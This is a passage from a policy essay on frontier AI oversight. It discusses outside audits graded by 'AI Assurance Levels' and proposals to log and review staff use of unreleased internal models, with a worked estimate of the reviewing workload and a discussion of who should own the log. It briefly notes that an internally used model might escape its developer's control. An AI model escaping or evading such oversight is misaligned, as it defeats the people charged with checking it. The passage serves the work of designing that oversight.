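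*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, develops the third layer. It proposes that outsiders with secure access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. It argues for examining the whole company, because a developer whose model passes its tests may still have poor security. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

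The paper also sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence they justify. The lowest is an audit of limited length and access, much like the outside testing developers already commission. At the highest, auditors verify continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them, which might be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. When a company announces that it has hired an auditor, the public could use such a scale to judge how much confidence the audit justifies. METR's access to Anthropic probably puts that arrangement above the lowest level, but the Accord does not require developers to go beyond the minimum.

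In an audit of this kind, the auditor still has no claim to check and no rule to apply if the developer has never claimed to record its staff's use of unreleased models and no standard requires it to.

### Proposals to record internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) addresses that gap. It covers powerful models that a company uses internally without releasing them. Such a model might escape its developer's control, but the paper also warns that a company could use it to accumulate a great deal of power unnoticed. It recommends written policies on which people and AI systems may use an internal model and for what purposes, with oversight bodies to supervise that use. Checking compliance with such a policy would require some kind of usage log.

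The law already requires something similar in finance. American securities brokers, whether or not they are listed, must keep their business communications, including internal messages, for at least three years, and store electronic records so that nobody can alter them undetected. They must also review a share of the messages. In recent years regulators have fined brokers and other financial firms more than $2 billion because staff, including senior managers, discussed business on personal phones that the firms didn't record. A chief executive would find it harder to avoid a usage log this way, because an unreleased model runs only on computers the company owns or rents.

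The volume of records would be manageable. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff who each start 40 sessions a day with its models, or 200,000 sessions in total. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. But if software flagged one session in a thousand, two reviewers could read all 200 flagged sessions. The software would miss some misuse, so the reviewers would also need to read a random sample, including some sessions by senior staff.

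Deciding who holds the log is harder. If the security team keeps it and answers to the chief executive, the chief executive can have sessions left out. The Accord's board committee would be a better owner, with the outside auditor checking that the number of logged sessions matches the computing the models used. Staff might object to the surveillance, and lawyers would worry that the log could become evidence in a lawsuit. The log would also reveal much of the company's research, so the company would have to guard it almost as carefully as the weights.
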